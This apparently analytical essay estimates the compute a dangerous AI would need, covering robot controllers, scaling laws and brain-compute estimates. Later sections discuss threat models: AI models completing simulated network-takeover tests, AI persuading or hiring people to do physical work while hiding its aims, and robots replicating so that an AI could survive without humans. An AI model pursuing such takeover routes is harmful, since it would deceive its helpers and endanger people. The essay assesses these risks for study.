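A robot has to respond before the situation changes, which limits the size of its controller. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how Google researchers ran into this limit with RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. They built versions with 5 billion to 55 billion parameters. The largest was the most capable, but it needed four chips outside the robot and could give only one to three commands a second. Later designers chose smaller models that output many commands at once. Physical Intelligence's first, π0, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to plan a second of movement. The largest robot-control models in wide use have about 15 billion parameters.

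Chips that fit inside a robot are also slower than data-centre chips. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 takes 28 milliseconds per pass on an H100, according to *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), but 101 and 210 milliseconds on two NVIDIA chips made for robots, according to *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026). An earlier version had 2 billion parameters, judging by its name in *GR00T N1* (2025). Google DeepMind instead runs a large model in a data centre, which sends its results to a small decoder on the robot, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025). Google DeepMind had to shrink the large model to cut its response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, and the whole system takes about 250 milliseconds.

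Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, runs different parts of its controller at different speeds. Figure's *Helix* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second, and an 80-million-parameter network that moves the upper body 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version with an additional 10-million-parameter network that keeps the robot balanced and runs 1,000 times a second.

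The table uses the two-operations rule for every estimate except the one for EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier used in Carlsmith's estimate from vision. DINOv3 is a much larger vision model that Meta released in 2025.

| System | Parameters | FLOP per output | Outputs per second | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 671 billion (37 billion per token) | 7 × 10¹⁰ per token | about 30 tokens | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
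| GPT-6 Astra, general | perhaps trillions | not published | not published | over 100,000 chips |
| EfficientNet-B2, vision | 9 million | 10⁹ per image | 10 to match people | 1.3 million images |
| DINOv3 (largest), vision | 7 billion | 3 × 10¹² per image | 10 to match people | 1.7 billion images |
| RT-2 (largest), robot | 55 billion | not published | 1–3 commands | 130,000 demonstrations |
| π0.7, robot | 5 billion | 10¹³ per pass | 2–3 passes | not published |
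| GR00T N1.7, robot | 2 billion in version N1 | not published | up to 36 passes | not published |
| Gemini Robotics, robot | not published | not published | about 4 passes | not published |
| Helix, scene and language | 7 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ per token | 7–9 passes | about 500 hours of robot data |
| Helix, upper-body movement | 80 million | at least 1.6 × 10⁸ per command | 200 commands | same 500 hours |
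| Helix 02, balance | 10 million | 2 × 10⁷ per command | 1,000 commands | over 1,000 hours of human motion |

The rule gives only a minimum for the compute of Helix's 80-million-parameter network, because it applies the same parameters at many positions in an image. Training compute is missing for the robots because their makers describe the training data instead, and most of the robots start from a language model that someone else already trained.

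The controllers could be small because they must run fast, even if good control takes a great deal of compute. Three other possible explanations are that robots are still much worse than people, that robot data are scarce, and that control takes little compute once a machine has learned it.

### Robots are still much worse than people

In August 2026 a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, according to Understanding AI (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds. Robots also did backflips in a televised martial arts show in February 2026.

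Robots are doing much less well at handling objects. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 tasks, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich, most of which an eight-year-old could do easily. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them. Its robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. To train a robot to turn a sock inside out, the company had people steer one through the task 176 times. Holson then published a harder list, which includes making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any task on that list.

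Running is easier for robots than handling objects, partly because "the floor doesn't do anything", as one robotics executive told Understanding AI. A simulator can model a flat floor accurately, so a robot can practise on it millions of times. Jim Fan of NVIDIA calls such a robot a "blind gymnast", which performs a routine perfectly until it meets an unexpected kerb. A crumpled shirt or a bag of crisps is much harder to simulate. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that more than 60 per cent of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times.

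A small controller that handles objects badly is not evidence that handling them well takes little compute. If human-level skill needed a hundred times as much compute as π0.7 uses, it would take 2 to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than the mid-range estimate for the entire brain.

Some of the gap comes from the robot's body, however. Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to fold a shirt by steering an industrial two-armed robot that they had never used for folding. The operators succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts, and the model, which also had no folding data from that robot, succeeded in 80 per cent. The model is therefore about as good as people at this task when they have to use the same grippers. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts. No robot hand yet combines its sensitivity, strength and reliability, and more compute would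 not supply the touch sensing that robot hands lack.

### A general model controls a robot arm

OpenAI did not design GPT-6 Astra, a general model, to interact with the physical world. But Hindustan Times reports that it can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a camera. Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI robotics employee, gave it an arm, some brushes and a reference image, and the picture was very good after five rounds. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) puts the price of the arm at about $150. Astra chose where the brush should go and watched the result through the camera, while ordinary software calculated the angle of each joint. "Teach itself" probably means that Astra corrected its attempts, not that its parameters changed.

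Painting suits such a system because the canvas stays still while the model computes. In 20 attempts at each task, Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. It was too slow to directly control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, and the run lasted five seconds.

General models are improving quickly at controlling robots. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic concluded that general models could not control humanoid robots without a separately trained controller underneath. On a standard set of robot arm tasks, the best of its models succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a specialised model. By September Astra had briefly topped another robot benchmark, ahead of specialised models. In a November test, nine general models steered a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced.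 According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine earned full marks for walking around a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 trials with a dishwasher they put five dishes in the rack in total.

Control of this kind is expensive. The testing company Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, which took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost an average of $164 each in AI processing. Robocurve then let the same model set movement speeds and send several commands at once. It succeeded every time, in a median of four minutes and for about $13 per attempt. Early prices are therefore a poor guide to how cheap such control could become.

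Specialised models remain much faster than general-purpose ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered with paper, while a specialised model took seven seconds. *Grana* (2026) reports a similar gap for judging how far a robot has got with a task. A 4-billion-parameter model took 0.16 seconds on an H100, while GPT-6 took 41.55 seconds over two requests. Some of GPT-6's time may have been spent waiting for a remote server, so the gap in operations could be smaller than the gap in time.

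A language model reasoning about where to put a gripper is much like a person doing long division. People are slow at arithmetic even though it takes little computation. Likewise, Astra's bills don't show that robot control inherently requires a lot of compute.

### Robot data are scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable collection of recorded movement exists, so companies are making their own. The Shanghai firm AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory", which includes a mock convenience store where people operate robots remotely. The start-up Asimov pays people to wear sensors while they work.

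One of the larger collections trained LingBot-VLA 2.0, from a company in the Ant Group. According to topicqueue, in *LeRobot v0.6.0 Adds World Models, Reward Models, and an Open GR00T*, the company describes it as 50,000 hours of robot activity and 10,000 hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint. At 50 commands a second, the robot part would contain

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 50 commands = 9 × 10⁹ commands

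DeepSeek used about 1,600 times as many tokens. A common guideline for language models is 20 training tokens per parameter. At 20 commands per parameter, the robot data would justify a network of about half a billion parameters, which is close to the size of π0.7's action expert. The guideline may not apply to movement, but it suggests that a much larger action expert would have too little data to learn from.

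A shortage of training data explains the size of robot controllers better than it explains why robots are clumsy. The 60,000 hours are nearly four times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet young children handle toys and clothes better than any robot. Children may learn more from an hour of their own experiments than robots learn from an hour of copying an operator. The difference also fits Erdil's view that evolution made the brain very good at learning such skills. In either case, a better learning method might reduce the data needed without making the finished controller larger.

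### Control may be cheap once learned

Balance is the best example of a skill that takes little compute to run. Figure's balance network needs only

2 × 10 million parameters × 1,000 commands per second = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

That is less than a hundredth of what R1 uses to write 30 tokens a second. Figure says the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, and that the robot using it walked around a kitchen, unloaded a dishwasher and loaded it again in four minutes without help. Training the network took much more compute than running it, with more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Moravec's paradox therefore holds for the difficulty of programming balance, but apparently not for the compute needed to run it.

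Figure chose the demonstration, and a kitchen floor is an easy test of balance. The larger networks above the balance controller also handle most of the task of finding the dishes and deciding how to hold them. In both Figure's design and π0.7, producing the movements takes far fewer parameters than interpreting the scene. If that remains true as robots improve, the heavy computation will be in perception, and a scientific AI that worked from written measurements could avoid most of it.

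All three explanations are partly right. Keeping a body steady on a flat floor takes little compute once learned. Nobody knows yet whether the same is true of handling unfamiliar objects, because no one has built a machine that does it well. Until someone does, the size of present controllers is better evidence of time limits and missing data than of how much compute the skill needs.

Planning can improve a robot's movements too. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that Google's robot model does better on multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour, when it writes down its next small movement before making it.

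### Training on images and on text

Vision may favour smaller models because of how it scales. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained many models from scratch on text and images together. For each training budget, they looked for the best division between a bigger model and more data. Writing C for training compute, they found that the best sizes grow as follows:

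| | Best number of parameters | Best amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Language | C⁰·⁴⁷ | C⁰·⁵³ |
| Vision | C⁰·³⁷ | C⁰·⁶³ |

With a hundred times more compute, the best language model would have about nine times as many parameters and the best vision model only five or six times as many. Vision therefore needs more data relative to language as models grow. Tong and colleagues calculate that the ratio of image data to text data should rise 14-fold as a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold by 1 trillion. The imbalance shrinks in a mixture of experts, where the best amount of data grows as compute to the power of 0.64 for vision and 0.59 for language.

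This supports the idea that vision takes more training than its parameter count suggests. But Tong and colleagues scored vision by how well the models generated images, which a robot or a scientist may not need. Their comparisons of finished models also stop at 10²¹ FLOP of training, so the figure for 1 trillion parameters is a long extrapolation.

*More Than Seeing* (2026) compares pairs of models that differ only in whether they receive the content of images, a test that Xu and colleagues wanted to run but could not. Removing that content left the trend for text almost unchanged, and average scores on 15 text benchmarks, including mathematics and logic, stayed close. The models that received image content did better at coding and common sense, however. Learning from images therefore seems to contribute little to reasoning in text, as the separability premise predicts, though these models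 still learned from text written by people who could see.

### How small a reasoning system can be

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau released in October 2025, has only 7 million parameters. It solved about 45 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, more than several large language models of the time, including R1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

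The network gets by with so few parameters because it applies the same two layers over and over, improving its answer each time. The two-operations rule fails badly here unless one counts every repetition. A grid has up to 900 cells, and the network goes over it about 240 times:

2 × 7 million × 900 cells × 240 repetitions = 3 × 10¹² FLOP

It also solves about a thousand altered versions of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and picks the most common answer. Although the model needs little memory, this brings its total compute to around 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about three times what R1 uses for a 10,000-token answer.

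It is also very narrow. It can't read or hold a conversation, and it has to train on a puzzle's own examples before it can attempt that puzzle. Large general models have since overtaken it, and one passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 within months. In the newer ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent, at a cost of $19,000. Astra got that score using software that preserves its reasoning between moves, but scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software. It finished 96 per cent of levels in fewer actions than the median person.

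Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, produces small reasoners that are less narrow. DeepSeek trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The small model solved 29 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o, a far larger model that was not trained to reason at length. It uses 3 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, about 1/25 as much as R1. But on graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, it scored 34 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for R1 and 25 per cent for guessing.

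The small model learned some of R1's method but little of its knowledge. Its low running compute therefore depends on someone having trained the large model first. Scientific work also requires a lot of knowledge, although a small model might look some of it up.

### Thinking time in people and models

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared the effort of thinking in people and machines more directly. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes the study, which appeared in November 2025. The team gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. They measured people's response times in milliseconds but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's speed depends on its hardware. The models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. The order of difficulty across problem types was also similar, with arithmetic the least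 demanding and ARC puzzles the most.

This fits the suggestion that, within one kind of task, problems that are harder for people are also harder for machines, even if people are far better at some kinds of task than at others. It also gives some reason to think R1's low compute use in contest mathematics isn't limited to mathematics. If the number of tokens rises in step with human thinking time, k should be roughly similar across these types of problem. But a correlation doesn't determine k, and the study didn't include tasks such as catching a ball or finding a cup in a cluttered sink.

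A model can do a task inefficiently even when it uses few tokens. R1 needs about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce ten tokens of arithmetic, while an ordinary processor adds two numbers in a single operation.

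## Whether planning and science without skilled hands are enough to be dangerous

The sufficiency premise claims that planning and scientific reasoning are enough to make an AI dangerous. Whether they are depends on the kind of harm. An AI could attack a computer network without hands. Making a weapon takes physical work, but people might do that work for an AI, knowingly or not. An AI that had to survive without people would need robots able to do most of what human workers do.

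### Attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether new models can take over simulated company networks, which takes a long chain of steps across many machines, all through software. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, called The Last Ones, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the test's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours.

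A month later, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed a second test, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That test focuses on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Someone who controls those computers can do physical damage without touching the equipment.

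AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours in a typical run and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

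The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team was defending the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also started the models further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

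The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also mentions recent real AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, though the term "AI-assisted" doesn't specify how much of the work the AI did. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts, though safeguards on public models may partly explain why no catastrophe followed. Planning and science without skilled hands seem to be enough to cause costly damage to computer systems, but nobody has shown that such attacks alone could cause deaths on the scale of a war or a pandemic.

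### Persuasion

An AI without hands might persuade people to do physical work for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, the persuaders argued for a position on British policy, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to an unrelated chat. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

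In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from writing quickly and at length. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This kind of persuasion evidently doesn't need a face, a voice or skill at reading people's expressions.

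Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid to talk, and giving away a few pence is very different from helping with a crime. However, an AI looking for helpers might need only one person in ten thousand to agree, and only for long enough to finish a task. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments can't show how likely that is, because they measured small changes in many people.

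### Manual skill in science

Experimental science depends heavily on manual skills that people learn through practice. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard who implants tiny lenses in the brains of mice. She has done the operation hundreds of times but struggles to explain it to a student she is training. The landmarks on the skull vary between mice, and she often just sees that the target should be a little to one side. Beginners can spend thirty minutes getting the mouse's head into its frame.

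Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but can't fully put into words. It is a particular problem for language models, which learn mostly from what people have put into words.

Machines have done repetitive laboratory work for decades. A blood analyser sold from 1957 let one technician run 60 tests an hour, and by the 1990s drug companies were screening hundreds of thousands of compounds a day. These machines repeat a fixed sequence and fail when a cap sticks or someone has misplaced a tube. Scientists use an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument, and only a few hundred of these have automated versions. Medra, a start-up, is trying to make general-purpose robots use ordinary instruments. Its founder, Michelle Lee, thinks robots will need five to ten years to match human dexterity. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Nautilus that researchers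 are "not even close".

These limits are a reasonable argument against the premise that planning and science are enough to be dangerous without skilled hands. Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments a scientist needs, but it usually can't replace them all, because nature doesn't always behave as the best theory predicts. An AI that needed a thousand delicate experiments would have to find people or machines to do them.

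### A trial with novices

If laboratory skill is hard to convey in words, a language model should give a beginner only limited help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model a virology procedure with potential for misuse. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

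The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did this (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), so the models gave no significant benefit.

Other results were slightly better for the models. People who had them succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across everyone enrolled. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined the data afterwards and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduce the chance of success, to 2.62.

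The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the main outcome. When planning it, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19 per cent of people without models and 40 per cent of those with them would finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants were also inexperienced with the models, and 40 per cent of those who had them never uploaded a picture of their work. But the trial was easier than real life in other ways, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials and split the procedure into separate tasks.

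The details of the result only partly support the common interpretation that manual skill is the bottleneck. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to show than to describe. But more than half of the group without models completed a task that the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn its techniques from a mentor. On another task, which required more analysis, the models often gave wrong answers. Such errors come from poor reasoning or missing knowledge, and later models may make fewer of them.

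### Other people's hands

Instead of teaching a beginner, an AI could hire a trained technician, pay a company to do the work, or send instructions to a remotely operated machine. The head of a large laboratory may not have handled a pipette for years, but still directs experiments that students and technicians carry out. Chahyadinata's skill may be impossible to put into words, but someone who wants the operation done can ask her to do it instead of learning it.

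This reply is strong for work that looks ordinary but weaker for dangerous work, because people with the right skills are also the most likely to recognise what they are being asked to do. They can refuse or report it, and every extra helper raises the risk of getting caught. Remote automated laboratories avoid some of this risk but mostly run fixed procedures, and the robots of 2026 are too clumsy to replace a skilled helper. Depending on people also slows an AI down, because it can read a field's literature in an afternoon but has to wait days or weeks for the results of an experiment.

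Mathematics and software don't require skilled hands. A theorem does no harm on its own, but the AISI tests show that skill with software is enough to attack a network. An AI that was good at software might also design better robot controllers and so depend less on people, though it would still need data from the physical world to train the controllers.

The need for manual skill looks like a serious obstacle to an AI working in secret on difficult experiments, but it is a much smaller one to an AI working for a government, company or criminal group that already employs people with the right skills.

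### Surviving without people

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, and two colleagues studied whether an AI could kill every human. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that the AI would have to do four things: aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without people to support it. The fourth matters because a first attack would leave survivors. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

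Vermeer's team deliberately excluded catastrophes short of extinction, so an AI could lack the fourth ability and still be capable of killing millions of people. The Existential Risk Observatory adds in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI which had taken lasting control could spend decades having people build the machines that would later replace them.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes points out that an AI without people would have to keep the power on, mine metals, and make replacement chips and robot parts. He imagines an AI left with one server, one solar cell and one remotely operated robot. The robot builds a crude second robot from salvaged car parts, the two build more, and their number keeps doubling. But if each robot needed 10,000 high-end graphics chips to control it, Byrnes writes, the story "basically falls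 apart". The AI would have to make that many chips for every new robot, and they are among the hardest things to manufacture.

Today's robots need far fewer chips than that. Physical Intelligence's controller uses less than half of one H100, but its robots couldn't run a mine or a chip factory. If robots that could do so needed a hundred times as much compute, a figure chosen only for illustration, each would need up to about 40 H100s, still far below 10,000.

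Self-sufficiency affects an AI's motives as well as its abilities. An AI that wanted to hold power for a long time would have good reason not to destroy the people who maintained its electricity supply. That reason gives no protection against an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, or against people who use an AI to do harm.

Byrnes also mentions, but doesn't believe, a claim that even an all-powerful AI would keep people as workers because human brains are such remarkable machines. Moravec's paradox makes the claim a little more plausible, since billions of people already have the skills that are hardest to build into machines. An AI that kept people alive for their labour could still treat them very badly.

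### Two different compute bills

The compute needed to do great harm can be much smaller than the compute needed to replace human labour. Suppose an AI runs M copies of a reasoning system, each using R FLOP/s, and controls N robots, each using P FLOP/s to see and move. It needs

M × R + N × P

N is zero for a network attack, and also when human helpers do the physical work, because their brains handle perception and movement. In both cases, any saving from leaving out perception and movement applies in full. M may be small too. Byrnes thinks that one or a few AIs able to do original science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could probably arrange a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

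An AI that replaced human workers would need a very large number of robots, N. If a self-sufficient economy took a million robots, controlling them would take 500,000 H100s at half an H100 each, or 40 million at 40 H100s each. The reasoning system in this argument doesn't include the compute for perception and movement, but the second part of the sum would include it once for every robot.

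## How far the argument lowers the compute that dangerous AI would need

Leaving out the brain's work on perception, movement and bodily regulation would roughly halve the compute that a reasoning AI needs. That reduction is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's own compute, for which plausible estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. Some people think a reasoning AI would need far less, such as one gaming graphics card or a home computer from 1995. Their estimates mainly assume that engineers could find a much more efficient design than the brain's, and depend hardly at all on leaving out parts of the brain.

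### The estimate as a product

The estimate multiplies three numbers:

brain's compute × share needed × cost on chips relative to the brain

The share needed covers everything the machine can't leave out, including any sensory and motor processing that reasoning uses. As before, k is the relative amount of compute. The table uses k = 1 and shows the result for a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and for the two ends of Carlsmith's preferred range.

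| Brain's compute (FLOP/s) | Half needed | A tenth needed | A hundredth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the figures run from a ten-thousandth of one chip to 50 chips. Only the column for a half has good support from counts of brain tissue. The column for a hundredth would be right only if a brain could do science with little more than the prefrontal cortex, with that region defined as narrowly as possible and its share of the brain measured by neuron count.

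Halving the compute would still let someone with a fixed stock of chips run twice as many copies of the AI. But learning that the brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s rather than 10¹⁵ would cut the estimate by a factor of ten.

Carlsmith's figure already includes the FLOP needed for each signal between neurons, so k should cover only the effect of a better or worse design. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than the reasons for going above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, and the brain had to evolve without being redesigned from scratch, while still being able to grow, fit in a skull and run on little energy.

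Estimating the compute needed for a task that machines already do doesn't require the brain's figure. R1 uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP on a contest problem, which is 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s over the 12 minutes that a contestant gets. The product is useful only for abilities that no machine has yet, such as planning a long programme of original experiments, and nobody can measure k for those abilities.

### Leaving out and redesigning

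People often give two reasons together for expecting a low compute figure: much of the brain is for seeing and moving, and evolution never selected brains for science. These reasons support different reductions. If much of the brain is irrelevant, engineers can leave that part out, which lowers the share needed. If the rest is badly suited to science, they can redesign it, which lowers k.

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) uses an analogy to show how different the two savings can be. A child's parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of blocks, and it does a couple of operations a second. Deleting half of the game's landscape might double its speed, but an ordinary calculator program on the same computer would be roughly a billion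 times as fast as the one made of blocks. Perhaps people do chess and science in a similarly roundabout way, on a brain that evolved for other things.

How much compute a redesign would save depends on whether science, like arithmetic, can be reduced to a short procedure. Both skills are recent in evolutionary terms, but while multiplication has a known procedure, nobody has written one down for coming up with good scientific ideas.

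### One gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes estimates how much compute it would take to run an AI that does original science as well as John von Neumann, about three years after researchers learn how to build one. He thinks that leaving out irrelevant processing, such as the sense of smell, would save "probably a factor of 2 or something, not orders of magnitude". Yet he gives a 75 per cent chance that a single RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2022, could run such an AI at human speed. He gives an 85 per cent chance that a top gaming PC of 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or better.

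Byrnes gets most of his reduction from other arguments. He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons but uses the lower figure for synapses, and he allows one operation per signal where Carlsmith allows up to 100. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a range that includes the card's 8.3 × 10¹³. He then divides by about 100, because engineers who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for chips instead of simulating neurons. He also expects a design better suited to science to lower the requirement further, by an uncertain amount.

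With the factors of 2 and 100, the top of his range becomes

10¹⁴ ÷ 2 ÷ 100 = 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s

which is less than 1 per cent of what the card can do. Without the factor of 2, it would still be only just over 1 per cent. Someone who thought that reasoning needed the entire brain could therefore accept nearly all of Byrnes's case.

The factor of 100 is the weak part of the argument, and Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify it. He later gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's emulator, written to copy the console exactly, had trouble running at full speed on a PC a thousand times as fast, though looser imitations had worked well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. An exact copy can therefore waste a lot of compute. But the comparison with the brain is limited, because nobody yet knows which details of a neuron matter to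 thought, whereas programmers could see which details of the console mattered to the games.

Byrnes worries most that AI researchers will miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with scale. Other forecasters expected an outcome closer to that one. When he wrote in January 2023, the median estimate of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that an AI on a par with people would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, which is 3,000 times his upper bound. He suggests that they may have assumed no important advances in algorithms. He also notes that their definition of such an AI was much less demanding than doing science at von Neumann's level, so a very large and inefficient system might meet it.

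### Is memory the real limit?

A reply under Byrnes's post argues that he is counting the wrong thing. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it can use each number it fetches from memory many times over, as it can when it serves many users at once. A card that runs one mind uses each stored connection about once per step, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. If a brain-like network handles 10¹⁴ signals a second and each signal requires one byte from memory, it needs

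10¹⁴ bytes per second ÷ 10¹² bytes per second per card = 100 cards

Storing the network is even harder. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 terabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the network would fill more than 4,000 cards.

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of present systems. R1 must read about 1.1 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory to generate 30 tokens a second. This is slightly more than an RTX 4090 can deliver, although the arithmetic would use only about 3 per cent of the card's computing capacity.

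Byrnes answers that a machine doesn't have to store one number for every synapse. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches each learn separately to detect edges, while a program can learn this once and apply it everywhere. From the size of language models, he guesses that an adult's useful knowledge would fit in 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. Most memories also seem to be unused at any moment, which is why people sometimes need a reminder to recall something they know.

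In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept his probabilities the same because he had already allowed for some error. But 100 gigabytes would fill the memory of more than four of the cards, and one card could read that much from memory only ten times a second, so his headline claim would not hold for a mind near the new limit.

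Jacob Cannell objects that compressing a memory increases the computation needed to use it. A compact network may have to use all its parameters for every answer, while a larger one can activate only the part it needs. Byrnes replies that the language model GPT-3 seems to use only about a tenth as many operations per "thought" as the brain's language areas, so the brain's larger storage doesn't appear to save it any computation. This reply is weak because it treats a step of GPT-3 as equal in value to a human thought.

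Estimates based on how fast information moves around the brain don't settle the matter either. Open Philanthropy reports a loose estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the brain moves information no faster than a V100, an older Nvidia chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts similarly compared the brain with supercomputers and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Memory requirements affect the minimum size of an installation more than the cost of each mind. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that it takes about 1,000 graphics chips to hold one brain-sized network in memory, and that the same chips could run 1,000 such networks. A company running many copies in a data centre would therefore pay for only about one chip per copy, while someone running a single AI in a basement would need all 1,000.

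### A crow designed for science

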